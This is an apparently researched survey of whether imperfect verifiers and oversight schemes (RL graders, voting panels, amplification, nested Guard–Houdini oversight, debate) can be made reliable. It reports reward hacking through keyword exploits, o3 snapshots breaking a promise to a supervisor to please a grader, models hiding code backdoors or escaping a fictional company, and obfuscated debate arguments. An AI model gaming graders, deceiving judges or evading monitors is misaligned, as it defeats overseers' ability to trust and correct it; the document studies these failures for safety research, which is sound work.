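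A verifier's false acceptances reduce reliability most on hard problems. If a model is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are right.

Dorner and colleagues developed the theory further for verifiers that give a score in *ROC-n-Reroll* (2025). With unlimited attempts, one can set a very strict cutoff and wait for an answer that clears it. The cap then depends on how well the verifier separates correct from wrong answers at the top of its scale. As Gupta and Joshi note, tests with few attempts cannot predict that cap, so a verifier that looks good in a small trial may perform worse than expected in a large one.

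### Training against a noisy verifier

Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection. The model writes several answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model's outputs shift towards whatever the verifier accepts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when this still teaches the model to be right. Let w be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In the simplest version of their analysis, which leaves out chance variation between samples, w changes at the rate

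dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and J = β − α is the amount by which true acceptances exceed false ones. Everything except J is positive, so w falls towards zero when J is positive and rises towards one when J is negative. J is positive exactly when Λ is above 1, so the critical point is the same as in the odds law.

One experiment tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

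| Correct programs accepted (β) | Wrong programs accepted (α) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. The theory also predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. That prediction remains open because no noisy run caught up with the clean one in 1,410 training steps. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the theory predicts that the remaining error eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of training. This is much slower than a threshold condition requires. If training penalizes moving too far from the original model, as it often does, the error settles above zero.

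The analysis assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, so α† equals α and there is nothing to exploit. Even with random errors, J is not always a reliable guide. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped (J = 0.4). In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B lost about four percentage points with 40% flipped.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) replaced the random errors with exploitable ones. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task on which correct scoring raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the keyword was "python", the model learned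 to write what looked like code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

In both cases the false-acceptance rate began low and rose as the model used the keyword more often. Once nearly every answer passes, the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training then stalls or collapses, depending largely on whether the behaviour that comes with the keyword helps or hurts the real task.

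A lower initial error rate did not always lead to better training results. One flawed verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on one side only. The second made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model's answers too far in one direction. So for training to succeed, true acceptances must exceed false ones on the outputs that training produces, not just at the start.

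This can fail even if nothing is deliberately seeking exploits. In one of the studies Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier's false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models whose answers it judged became stronger, because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. The study involved no training against the verifier.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model usually has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, but a model that has learned about graders in general may rely less on chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

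They therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 other sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, even over trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices changed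 comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and company leadership.

The size of the trend varied between tasks, and the promise test compared only two snapshots. The results also don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. But they are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader at the expense of its developers' wishes. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

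For the threshold question, this means α can depend on what information the prover has about the verifier. A false-acceptance rate measured on a model with little information about its grader may underestimate the rate for the same model later in training.

### Does training degrade gracefully?

A common reply to these worries is that training already works despite exploitable verifiers. If a model finds an exploit, people notice the bad outputs, label them and retrain the verifier so that the exploit no longer earns reward. On this view, weak verifiers make training more expensive but do not make it fail.

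Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide the best evidence that performance declines gradually as a verifier becomes less reliable. They trained a model on Python problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed the verdicts on all of its answers to a question. Reversals on up to 20% of occasions reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, and 30% reduced it by about two, though the uncertainty was wider than one point. Reversed verdicts train the model in the wrong direction and cancel out an equal share of correct ones, so with 20% reversed, 60% of the correct signal remains on average.

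It cancels because the reversals fall on different questions each time. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots or establish a threshold for verifier accuracy. When they used AI judges instead, a judge with 30 billion parameters brought the model to a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with correct scoring. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the true score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. The model still finished well above its starting score of 0.487, so even this was not a complete failure, but more training made it worse. (Each judge had only one run.)

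Repairs also help. Egashira and colleagues found that a correct verifier on every tenth training step was enough to overcome a plateau. Preventing a collapse took one on every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the planted pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on exploits they had found, which prevented all eight of the collapses seen before. But another search found new inputs that passed the retrained judges between about 9% and 31% of the time.

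Training therefore degrades gradually if errors are random, or if somebody can recognise an exploit and correct the verifier often enough. The second condition is easy to meet for sums and short programs, but hardest to meet for work that people cannot judge themselves. A verifier could decline to judge unfamiliar outputs, which would lower α†, but it would also reject some correct work and would have to recognise which outputs are unfamiliar. The evidence on both sides is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

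### When some of the verifiers lie

In the second case, some of the verifiers deliberately vote the wrong way, whether or not the prover is honest. Byzantine generals who exchange unsigned messages need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars. A panel of AI verifiers can do it with 2f + 1 if an ordinary program collects the votes, because a liar then can't report different votes to different colleagues. If the honest verifiers never err, their f + 1 votes outnumber the f false ones.

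Patel and colleagues also use 2f + 1 for the Six Sigma Agent, but they justify it by treating model errors like computer crashes. The trusted count is a better justification, because a mistaken model, unlike a crashed computer, gives a wrong answer instead of none.

Honest verifiers do make mistakes, which lowers the number of liars a panel can tolerate. Suppose a share φ of a large panel lies, approving all wrong work and rejecting all correct work, and the others err independently. Wrong work then gets a share φ + (1 − φ)α of the votes, and correct work gets (1 − φ)β. An acceptance threshold can separate the two only if

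φ < J / (1 + J), where J = β − α

With perfect honest verifiers, the limit on the share of liars is one half. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, it is 37.5%. Below the limit, adding verifiers still drives the error to zero, but the number needed rises steeply as the share of liars grows. By the bound used for the jury theorem, an error below one in a thousand takes 39 such verifiers if all are honest, about 140 if a fifth of them lie, and about 670 if 30% lie. If the prover searches for what the honest verifiers wrongly accept, α† has to replace α. The formula also assumes that verifiers vote without conferring. If they deliberate, a much cleverer liar may change honest votes as well.

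All of this requires a limit on the number of liars. For copies of one model, such a limit makes sense only for faults that reach the copies separately. If only one copy reads a file with hidden malicious instructions, there is one liar. If the fault comes from the model's training, every copy has it, so either all the copies are liars or none are. Saying that at most a third of the copies are untrustworthy then amounts to assuming that the model can be trusted. Patel and colleagues assume that calls with different random seeds make independent errors, but a new seed does not remove a fault that the model learned in training.

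Counting models makes more sense than counting copies. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of copies of three models, and each model's copies all vote the same way. One model always lies. The other two are honest, with α = 0.2, and make independent errors. A wrong change passes whenever either honest model is mistaken, which happens 36% of the time, however many copies there are. One honest model alone would pass only 20% of wrong changes.

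Models from different companies may also share an incentive to lie. Højmark and colleagues point to signs of reasoning about graders in models from several developers. If reinforcement learning produces this tendency wherever companies use it, a panel of models from three companies could still lack an honest majority when a false verdict earns a better score.

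## Can verifiers be used to build stronger verifiers without errors growing?

The verifiers considered so far could all judge the work they were given, though imperfectly. Some work will be too hard for any single trusted verifier. A long-standing proposal is to combine many weak verifiers into a stronger one, use it to oversee a stronger model, and repeat, but errors could accumulate with each repetition.

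In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano divided the task into two steps. Capability amplification combines many weak, fast agents into one strong, slow agent, for instance by splitting a question into parts. This reduces reliability, which the second step, reliability amplification, has to restore. In Christiano's wider plan, iterated amplification, developers train a new model to imitate each group of agents but run faster, and copies of that model form the next group.

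### Why combining agents multiplies failures

In Christiano's analysis, each agent honestly tries to help the group and correct its mistakes, but with probability ε an adversary replaces it. A single adversary may ruin the group's answer, so if ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the group can fail 9.6% of the time. Another round of combining multiplies the rate again. Even if ε is one in a million, six rounds of combining in groups of ten produce a group of a million agents, which can fail 63% of the time.

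The checked recursion described earlier avoids this growth in errors because reviewers who make independent mistakes examine every part. In reliability amplification, the agents have to check one another. Debate tries to skip most of the steps by having a judge examine only what two models dispute.

### A vote among three agents

In Christiano's method, three agents talk for a while. Each then proposes an action and approves any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The outcome depends on how many of the agents are bad.

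| Bad agents | Probability | Probability if ε = 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% | Good |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% | Depends on the vote |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.03% | Assumed bad |

Let r be the chance that the bad proposal wins when exactly one agent is bad. The failure rate after the vote is then about 3rε + 3ε². If the good agents cannot recognise good proposals, their choice is no better than random, so r is 1/3 and the vote doesn't reduce the failure rate. If they always recognise good proposals, r is zero and only the last row of the table matters. There are three pairs of agents, and both agents in a given pair are bad with probability ε², so the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

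Voting lowers the failure rate for any r below 1/3 when ε is small enough, and the vote can be repeated with groups in place of single agents. But the number of agents needed depends heavily on r. Starting from a failure rate of 1%, two rounds of perfect voting, with nine agents in total, bring it below one in a million. If r is 10%, the same reduction takes eight rounds and 6,561 agents. At that value of r, the number of agents grows almost in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the target failure rate, which is much faster than a threshold condition allows.

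A series of decisions is harder still. Suppose three agents are designing a large program and each has a different plan. Choosing one agent's first move commits the group to that agent's plan, and if that agent fails later, the other two cannot continue it. Christiano therefore requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

### Three differences from redundant computation

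Redundant computation relies on a single right answer. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents can count only exact matches, the bad answer is as likely to win as any good one, so the failure rate stays at 1% however many agents vote. If the 99 good answers were identical, a majority vote among three agents would reduce it to 0.03%. When the good answers differ, the group can still succeed if the agents recognise good answers other than their own.

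The agents also need roughly equal abilities. Unlike a noisy gate, a highly capable adversary might persuade two weaker agents to approve its proposal. If it succeeds more than a third of the time, the vote increases the failure rate. The adversary could also persuade them to choose whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they haven't noticed.

Finally, agents who have to criticise and debate proposals within a fixed time have less of it left to work on the problem, so the group may be less capable than a single agent working alone. By contrast, using three copies of each gate in a circuit requires more hardware but doesn't change the function the circuit computes.

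### The break-even condition

Because each step undoes some of the other's work, the question is whether a combination of the two makes progress. Suppose a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

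The capability gained per unit of log-reliability lost must exceed the capability lost per unit of log-reliability gained. The condition uses logarithms because capability adds up from round to round while failure rates multiply. Restoring the reliability lost in one capability round takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds. Together, those rounds reduce capability by Δ × log R′ / log R, which must be less than the Δ′ gained in the capability round.

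For example, suppose each capability round combines ten agents, so R′ = 10. With r = 10%, a vote divides the failure rate by about 3.3, and about 1.9 votes cancel one capability round. Each vote can then lose up to 52% of the capability gained in a round. With r = 30%, only slightly better than chance, about 22 votes are needed, and each can lose no more than 4.6%. Twenty-two nested votes of three would also need about 31 billion agents, and the condition doesn't account for the resources to run them.

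The condition sets a threshold on the rates at which the two steps trade capability for reliability, and it does not include the failure rate ε. Von Neumann's condition, by contrast, required gates to err less often than a fixed amount. Here, agents that fail once in a billion tasks may miss the threshold if voting reduces their capability too much, even though agents that fail once in a thousand meet it.

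The perfect vote is an exception because its R grows as failures become rarer. Suppose one capability round more than makes up for the capability lost in one vote, but raises the failure rate from ε to 10ε. The vote then turns this into 300ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. Concatenated quantum codes have a similar threshold on error.

Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain, and he gave no estimates of the four quantities. These quantities could change as the agents become more capable, and then one successful round would be weak evidence about the next. He also noted that the failure rate can't fall below a limit set by the reliability of the people involved and of the training itself, so the result may not be arbitrarily reliable even if the condition holds.

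### Inputs on which every copy fails

Voting helps only when the copies fail independently. Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Ten copies that read the same argument will all fail. Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

His idea is to break every question into pieces so simple that none of them can contain an attack. He measures simplicity by imagining that a person makes up questions at random. If the person produces question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

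k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent, and k₀ the complexity below which questions cannot be broken down further. The scheme requires k₀ < k_A, so that the group can break down anything complex enough to be an attack before any member has to deal with it.

The pieces of a split question are not always simpler than the original. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?" partly because many other questions also lead to it. Under Christiano's definition, if questions split into N pieces, a piece is guaranteed to be simpler than the original if nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 pieces, that limit is 1 in 32, so to meet this condition each piece has to leave out about five bits of information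 about the original.

Christiano estimated that ten people could test about two million questions a year, and that with some deliberate searching they could cover the equivalent of 100 million random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). An automated search could test AI agents much faster, but each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of questions to test.

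This restriction again reduces capability. For example, no member of a group translating a French sentence could read the whole sentence, so the translation would be worse. Christiano did not know whether agents restricted to such simple questions could still reason their way to arbitrarily difficult conclusions, and he expected to have to replace his definition of complexity.

### Yudkowsky's objections

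In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly objects that a system made of good parts need not be good as a whole. He imagines a vast bureaucracy whose members each work for one day and never see the overall plan. They can learn algebra in that day, but together they produce a design that depends on advanced calculus. They would be like clerks who operate a computer by hand without understanding the program. Their good intentions could not influence the design, because none of them would know what it was for.

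Christiano agreed that combining good agents does not guarantee a good system. He claimed that bad behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures within a system, so developers should start with agents free of those pressures and combine them without adding any. He accepted that if combining the agents did add such pressures, the plan would face the original problem again. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

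This objection is serious for any threshold result. The break-even condition is based on the number of bad agents, so it doesn't cover a failure by a group whose members are all good.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a trained model could safely replace a group of people. An exact imitation would keep their good intentions, but a system able to imitate them exactly would have to be more capable than they are, and somebody would have to oversee that system. An inexact imitation might quickly lose those intentions. Christiano replied that he did not rely on exact imitation and wanted imitations whose mistakes would make them less competent without making them harmful.

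A related objection is that side effects are hard to rule out. It is easy to confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano answered that a smarter overseer would examine the weaker agent's reasoning for signs of side effects, and other techniques would search for situations in which the agent might behave very badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

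They disagreed less about computational overhead. Yudkowsky criticised a version of the plan that trained a million predictors to find an honest one. Christiano said this was only an illustration and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. Two rounds of voting among three agents already use nine agents in place of one, which is close to that limit unless a single trained model can replace them.

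### Scaling laws for nested oversight

Christiano did not measure the key quantities in his argument. Engels et al. took a more empirical approach to what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model, and the stronger model then becomes the trusted one at the next level.

They treat each level as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model trying to escape oversight, the Houdini. Both players have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

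p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings in that game. Equal players win half the time each, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The team compared these ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once play is as good as it can get.

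The team fitted such lines for four games. The last column of the table gives the chance of success, as estimated in the paper's latest version, when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability and each game uses its best number of levels.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Get four of the five villagers eliminated without being identified | Guard | 13.5% |
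| Debate | Persuade a judge who cannot see the source text | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a working fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The Backdoor Code result is slightly less worrying than it looks, because stronger models did better mainly by producing working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker models'.

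The best number of levels depends on how much the game favours the Guard. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both players' game ratings, and that a Guard has an advantage of a points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If n equal levels cover a total gap of G points, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(n) = (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))^(−n)

With a gap of 500 points and a Guard advantage of 200, oversight succeeds 15% of the time with one level, 18% with two, 16% with three and 14% with four. Adding levels makes each contest easier for the Guard, but it has to win every contest. A single level is best if the Guard has no advantage, and the best number approaches one level for every 174 points of the gap as the advantage becomes very large. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from general ability, the best number rises with the gap. In Backdoor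 Code, two levels are best for a middle range of gaps and one for larger gaps.

No threshold number of levels makes this kind of nested oversight arbitrarily reliable. The Guard has some chance of losing even to a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra level adds that chance again. By the formula above, the Guard needs an advantage of about 1,520 points to keep the failure rate to one in a thousand over a 400-point gap, and no number of levels can make up for a smaller advantage. The model has no step like Christiano's vote, which would reduce the failure rate between levels.

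The fitted lines are useful for comparing games and finding where a smarter overseer would help, but they are poor evidence of how likely people are to keep control of a future system. The models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so every estimate in the table extrapolates beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The team instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and they may behave differently from a model that learned to deceive in training. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped.

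The calculation also multiplies the levels' success rates as if they were independent. If several generations of models share a blind spot, the true figure could be quite different. And the calculation assumes that a Houdini the Guard has beaten becomes a trustworthy Guard, which none of the four games tests.

### Does the chain of overseers ever end?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no chain of AI overseers can certify a general AI as safe. The argument relies on Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

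Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to whether an AI system that can run any program and rewrite itself will remain safe after its next rewrite. An overseer simple enough to be fully predictable can examine only part of such a system's behaviour and can miss violations in the rest. An overseer able to represent all of that behaviour must be a general AI too, so no algorithm can certify that it will still work after its own next rewrite. The same is true of any third system added to oversee the second, and every finite chain of overseers therefore has an uncertified system at the top.

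Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program. In 2021, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to an earlier argument of this kind. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that engineers only need to understand particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Developers can also write programs to be easier to verify.

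They can also restrict the system itself. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that safety is decidable for a system that always stops and takes inputs of limited size, because one could check every input. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, since 100-bit inputs already give about 10³⁰ cases. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a certificate for one such system does not carry over to its next version.

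Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to check each output as it appears and replace any that a judge rejects with a safe default. The overseer then doesn't have to predict everything the system might do. Even a weak overseer can be very reliable at this narrower job, just as a proof checker can reliably check a proof it could never have found. But the outputs are only as safe as the judge's standard, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

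Undecidability is probably not the main limit for today's language models. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) notes that models with a fixed context window and finite precision fall outside the strict scope of Rice's theorem, though verifying them can still take an impractical amount of computation. Agarwal argues that no procedure can certify only safe systems, certify all safe systems and also run quickly. Any two of these are possible together, so an overseer can be fast and certify only safe systems if it also rejects some safe ones.

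Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured how often this kind of obstacle arises. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% eventually performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of these violations, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. But a program can also be written to defeat a particular checker, by getting the checker's verdict and then doing the opposite. Every checker in the study that took less than the full time allowed was wrong about the program written against it. As with the verifiers in the previous section, good performance on typical cases gave no protection against an opponent who knew the checker.

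A threshold result would not require a certificate for every overseer, just as von Neumann's circuits can be reliable without anyone certifying the individual gates.

Statistical tests can give similar assurance for a limited set of tasks. Suppose the overseer freezes the system and then draws 3,000 test cases at random from the tasks it will perform. By the rule for error-free trials given earlier, passing every test would limit the system's failure rate to about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the overseer can recognise a failure and the system cannot tell a test from real work. This limits only the average failure rate, so a rare but disastrous input could still exist, and the overseer has to repeat the tests whenever the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an evolving system could pass every test at every stage and still fail just outside the tested inputs, but that construction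 relies on the test inputs being fixed in advance. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a given system ever fails in the way the theorems allow is an empirical question.

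## What does debate guarantee when the judge is noisy and the argument is too long to read?

Debate needs a trustworthy judge only at the end, whereas nested oversight needs a trustworthy model at every level. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI models argue about a question in front of a human judge. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains exactly what the other loses. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold only for some questions and judges.

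### One path through a large argument

The full argument for an answer is often a huge tree of claims, supporting claims and objections. A debate follows a single path through the tree, because the debaters pursue only the point they disagree on.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Alice gives a total, and Bob thinks it is wrong. The judge cannot count them all, but can do simple sums and test a single number. Alice then has to say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. They divide that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds only one number is left. The judge tests it and declares the winner.

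Complexity theory describes how much debate adds to the judge's abilities. A judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some power of the question's length, can by itself answer the questions in the class P. If someone gives it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP. With a debate between perfect players, it can answer everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the fewest bits of transcript it must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few are enough.

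The methods in earlier sections reduced errors by adding verifiers whose mistakes were independent. Debate relies instead on one honest opponent who can find the flaw. To expose a false count of the primes below 2⁴⁰, Bob has to pick a false half 40 times in a row. If he picks correctly 99% of the time, he succeeds in 67% of debates, and if he picks correctly 99.9% of the time, he succeeds in 96%. If he guesses, his chance may be as low as one in a trillion. He often can't recover from a wrong choice, because Alice's count for the half he chose may be true.

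Irving and colleagues suggest using copies of one model as the two debaters, so that they are equally able. This stops Alice from overwhelming a weaker opponent. But copies tend to share mistakes, and if Bob believes the same false claim as Alice, he will not dispute it.

The judge limits the reliability of the whole debate, as the last gate does in a circuit. The final question is small, so several people can easily vote on it, which Irving and colleagues list as one remedy for weak judges. They also infer from the PSPACE result that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They do not calculate this threshold, and they leave open whether people are above it.

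Irving and colleagues' one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and, when they were chosen at random, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. Many of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, and a 4 was particularly easy to pass off as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest player from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Some of the remaining error therefore came from a fixed weakness that a liar could look for, rather than from chance.

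### A judge whose answers vary

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes, and the judge needs far less. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step, so a transcript of a million steps requires one human judgement.

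To model a noisy judge, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer at random. Each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and each answer is an independent draw, even when the question is repeated. Because a step in the computation can now come out either way, Alice has to state its probability. In a computation of T steps, a dishonest Alice could shift every probability by about 1/T, which is too little for anyone to notice at any one step but may be enough to change the final result.

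Their theorem therefore covers only computations that are not too sensitive to the judge. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the judge's answer probabilities by at most s changes the probability of the verdict by less than K × s. For example, suppose a computation asks the judge 1,000 questions and accepts only if every answer is "yes". If the judge would normally say "yes" every time, K is about 1,000. If the computation instead accepts when most answers are "yes", and each answer is "yes" two-thirds of the time, K is only about 6, because small changes in the probabilities rarely change the majority.

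The debate then goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of the sum decides how the step comes out, so neither can steer the result if the other plays fairly.
3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge answers the disputed question many times, and Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close to her figure.
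4. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the raters look at only that study.

The number of questions the judge answers is proportional to K², regardless of how long the computation is. The judge accepts Alice's claim with probability at least 0.6 if it is correct and she is honest, and at most 0.4 if it is wrong and Bob is honest. The whole debate therefore acts like a single verifier with β of at least 0.6 and α of at most 0.4.

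Such a verifier is poor, but its accuracy is above the jury theorem's threshold, and its errors are independent from one debate to the next. The bound used for majority votes puts the error below one in a thousand after about 350 debates and below one in a million after about 700. So debate satisfies the threshold condition when the judge's errors are purely random and one debater is honest.

The "constant amount of human judgement" that debate requires can be very large. With the constants in the published proof, the judge answers the disputed question about 20 million times when K is 1, and about 700 million times when K is 6. These constants are probably far from the best possible. An honest Alice also has to predict the share of raters who would say "yes" to within about 0.08 percentage points at every step, even when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming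 too much accuracy from the debaters.

The guarantee covers only random errors by the judge, because the theorem defines the correct result as the one the computation would reach with this judge answering its questions. If nine out of ten raters accept a certain fallacy, Alice wins by predicting that nine out of ten will accept it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a fixed set of questions.

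### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her full argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. For a large software change, she would have to explain every line in advance. Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, avoids this because the debaters expand only the parts they dispute, but it works only if Bob knows which part to dispute.

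Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless says it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the debate kept dividing the range, the honest debater would need about a thousand correct choices in a row to reach a factor, which amounts to factoring the number.

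The judge cannot rule against every argument with no visible flaw, because honest arguments have no visible flaw either. Suppose the honest debater proves that the fast test works, and the dishonest one replies that some step must be wrong but that it is hard to say which. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

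Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably handle the RSA example, because finding a mistake in a short proof is clearly easier than factoring a huge number. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments gave the judge no such obvious clue.

A debater who has to defend a wrong answer picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. The debater either soon reaches a true sub-claim or collects false premises that can support almost anything.

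A noisy judge makes this worse. Honest arguments about physics also ran to dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to expect of a judge.

Debate researchers have concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. Random checks can do this for short arguments, and for longer ones whose conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. The judge needs about 3,000 random checks, with repeats allowed, to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least a quarter of the steps are false, 11 checks give the same chance of finding a false step.

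### Estimating where the flaw might be

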